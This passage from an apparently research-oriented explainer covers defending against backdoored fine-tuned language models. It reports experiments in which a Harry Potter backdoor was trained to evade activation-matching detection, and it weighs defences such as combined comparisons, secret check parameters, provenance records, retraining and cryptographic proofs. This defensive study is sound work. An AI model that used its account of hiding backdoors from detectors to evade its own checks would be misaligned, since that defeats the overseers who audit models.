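Activation matching has given a more encouraging result. Haselhorst and colleagues trained six versions of their Harry Potter backdoor to evade it. The original backdoor activated on every prompt containing the trigger, but the new versions activated on only 13% to 48% of them and sometimes activated without the trigger. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which ranked first among the 518 prompt groups for the original, ranked between 9th and 86th for the new versions. The best-hidden version also worked least often.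 For this backdoor, at least, the difference in hidden states seems closely tied to the behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They tried only one backdoor and one general approach to hiding it. A backdoor that works 13% of the time could be enough for an attacker who can send the same request repeatedly.

### Making a clean result more informative

A defender can start by combining comparisons that fail in different ways. Suppose two methods each miss 20% of poisoned models. If their misses are independent, only 4% pass both, but if they miss the same models, 20% still do. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining a comparison of weights with one of hidden states. In their tests, each attempt to hide the whale backdoor from one comparison left it detectable by the other. They didn't test an attacker who targeted both at once, so the two methods' misses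 may not be independent against a determined attacker. Running two methods also produces more false alarms.

Keeping the details of the check private also helps. Haselhorst and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how activation matching works but not which ordinary prompts or random seed the defender will use. A defender can publish the method so that others can find its faults, but keep the prompts, seeds, clean fine-tunes and exact threshold secret. Khilar adds that the defender's choice of weights to examine should depend as little as possible on the suspect model, because the attacker controls everything in it. But secrecy prevents outsiders from verifying the error rates, which are already uncertain when the defender has tested only a few clean models.

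Records of where the data and models came from can rule out some attacks that no comparison would reveal. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training, so a dataset handed over later proves little. Before the run, a provider can save a fingerprint of the dataset, which would reveal any later deletion, and record the supplier of each part, the exact base model, the training settings and the random seeds.

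Where possible, a customer should ask for the data as well as the model and repeat the fine-tuning themselves, from a trusted base model and with their own random seeds. They can then discard the supplier's weights, along with any backdoor written directly into them. Retraining would not remove poison in the data, but the customer could now screen the examples too. For a small adapter, this may cost little more than a thorough audit.

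If the customer can't repeat the training, the supplier could in principle prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach works best when the supplier contributes only computing power, because a customer who relies on the supplier's expertise may not be able to specify the procedure.
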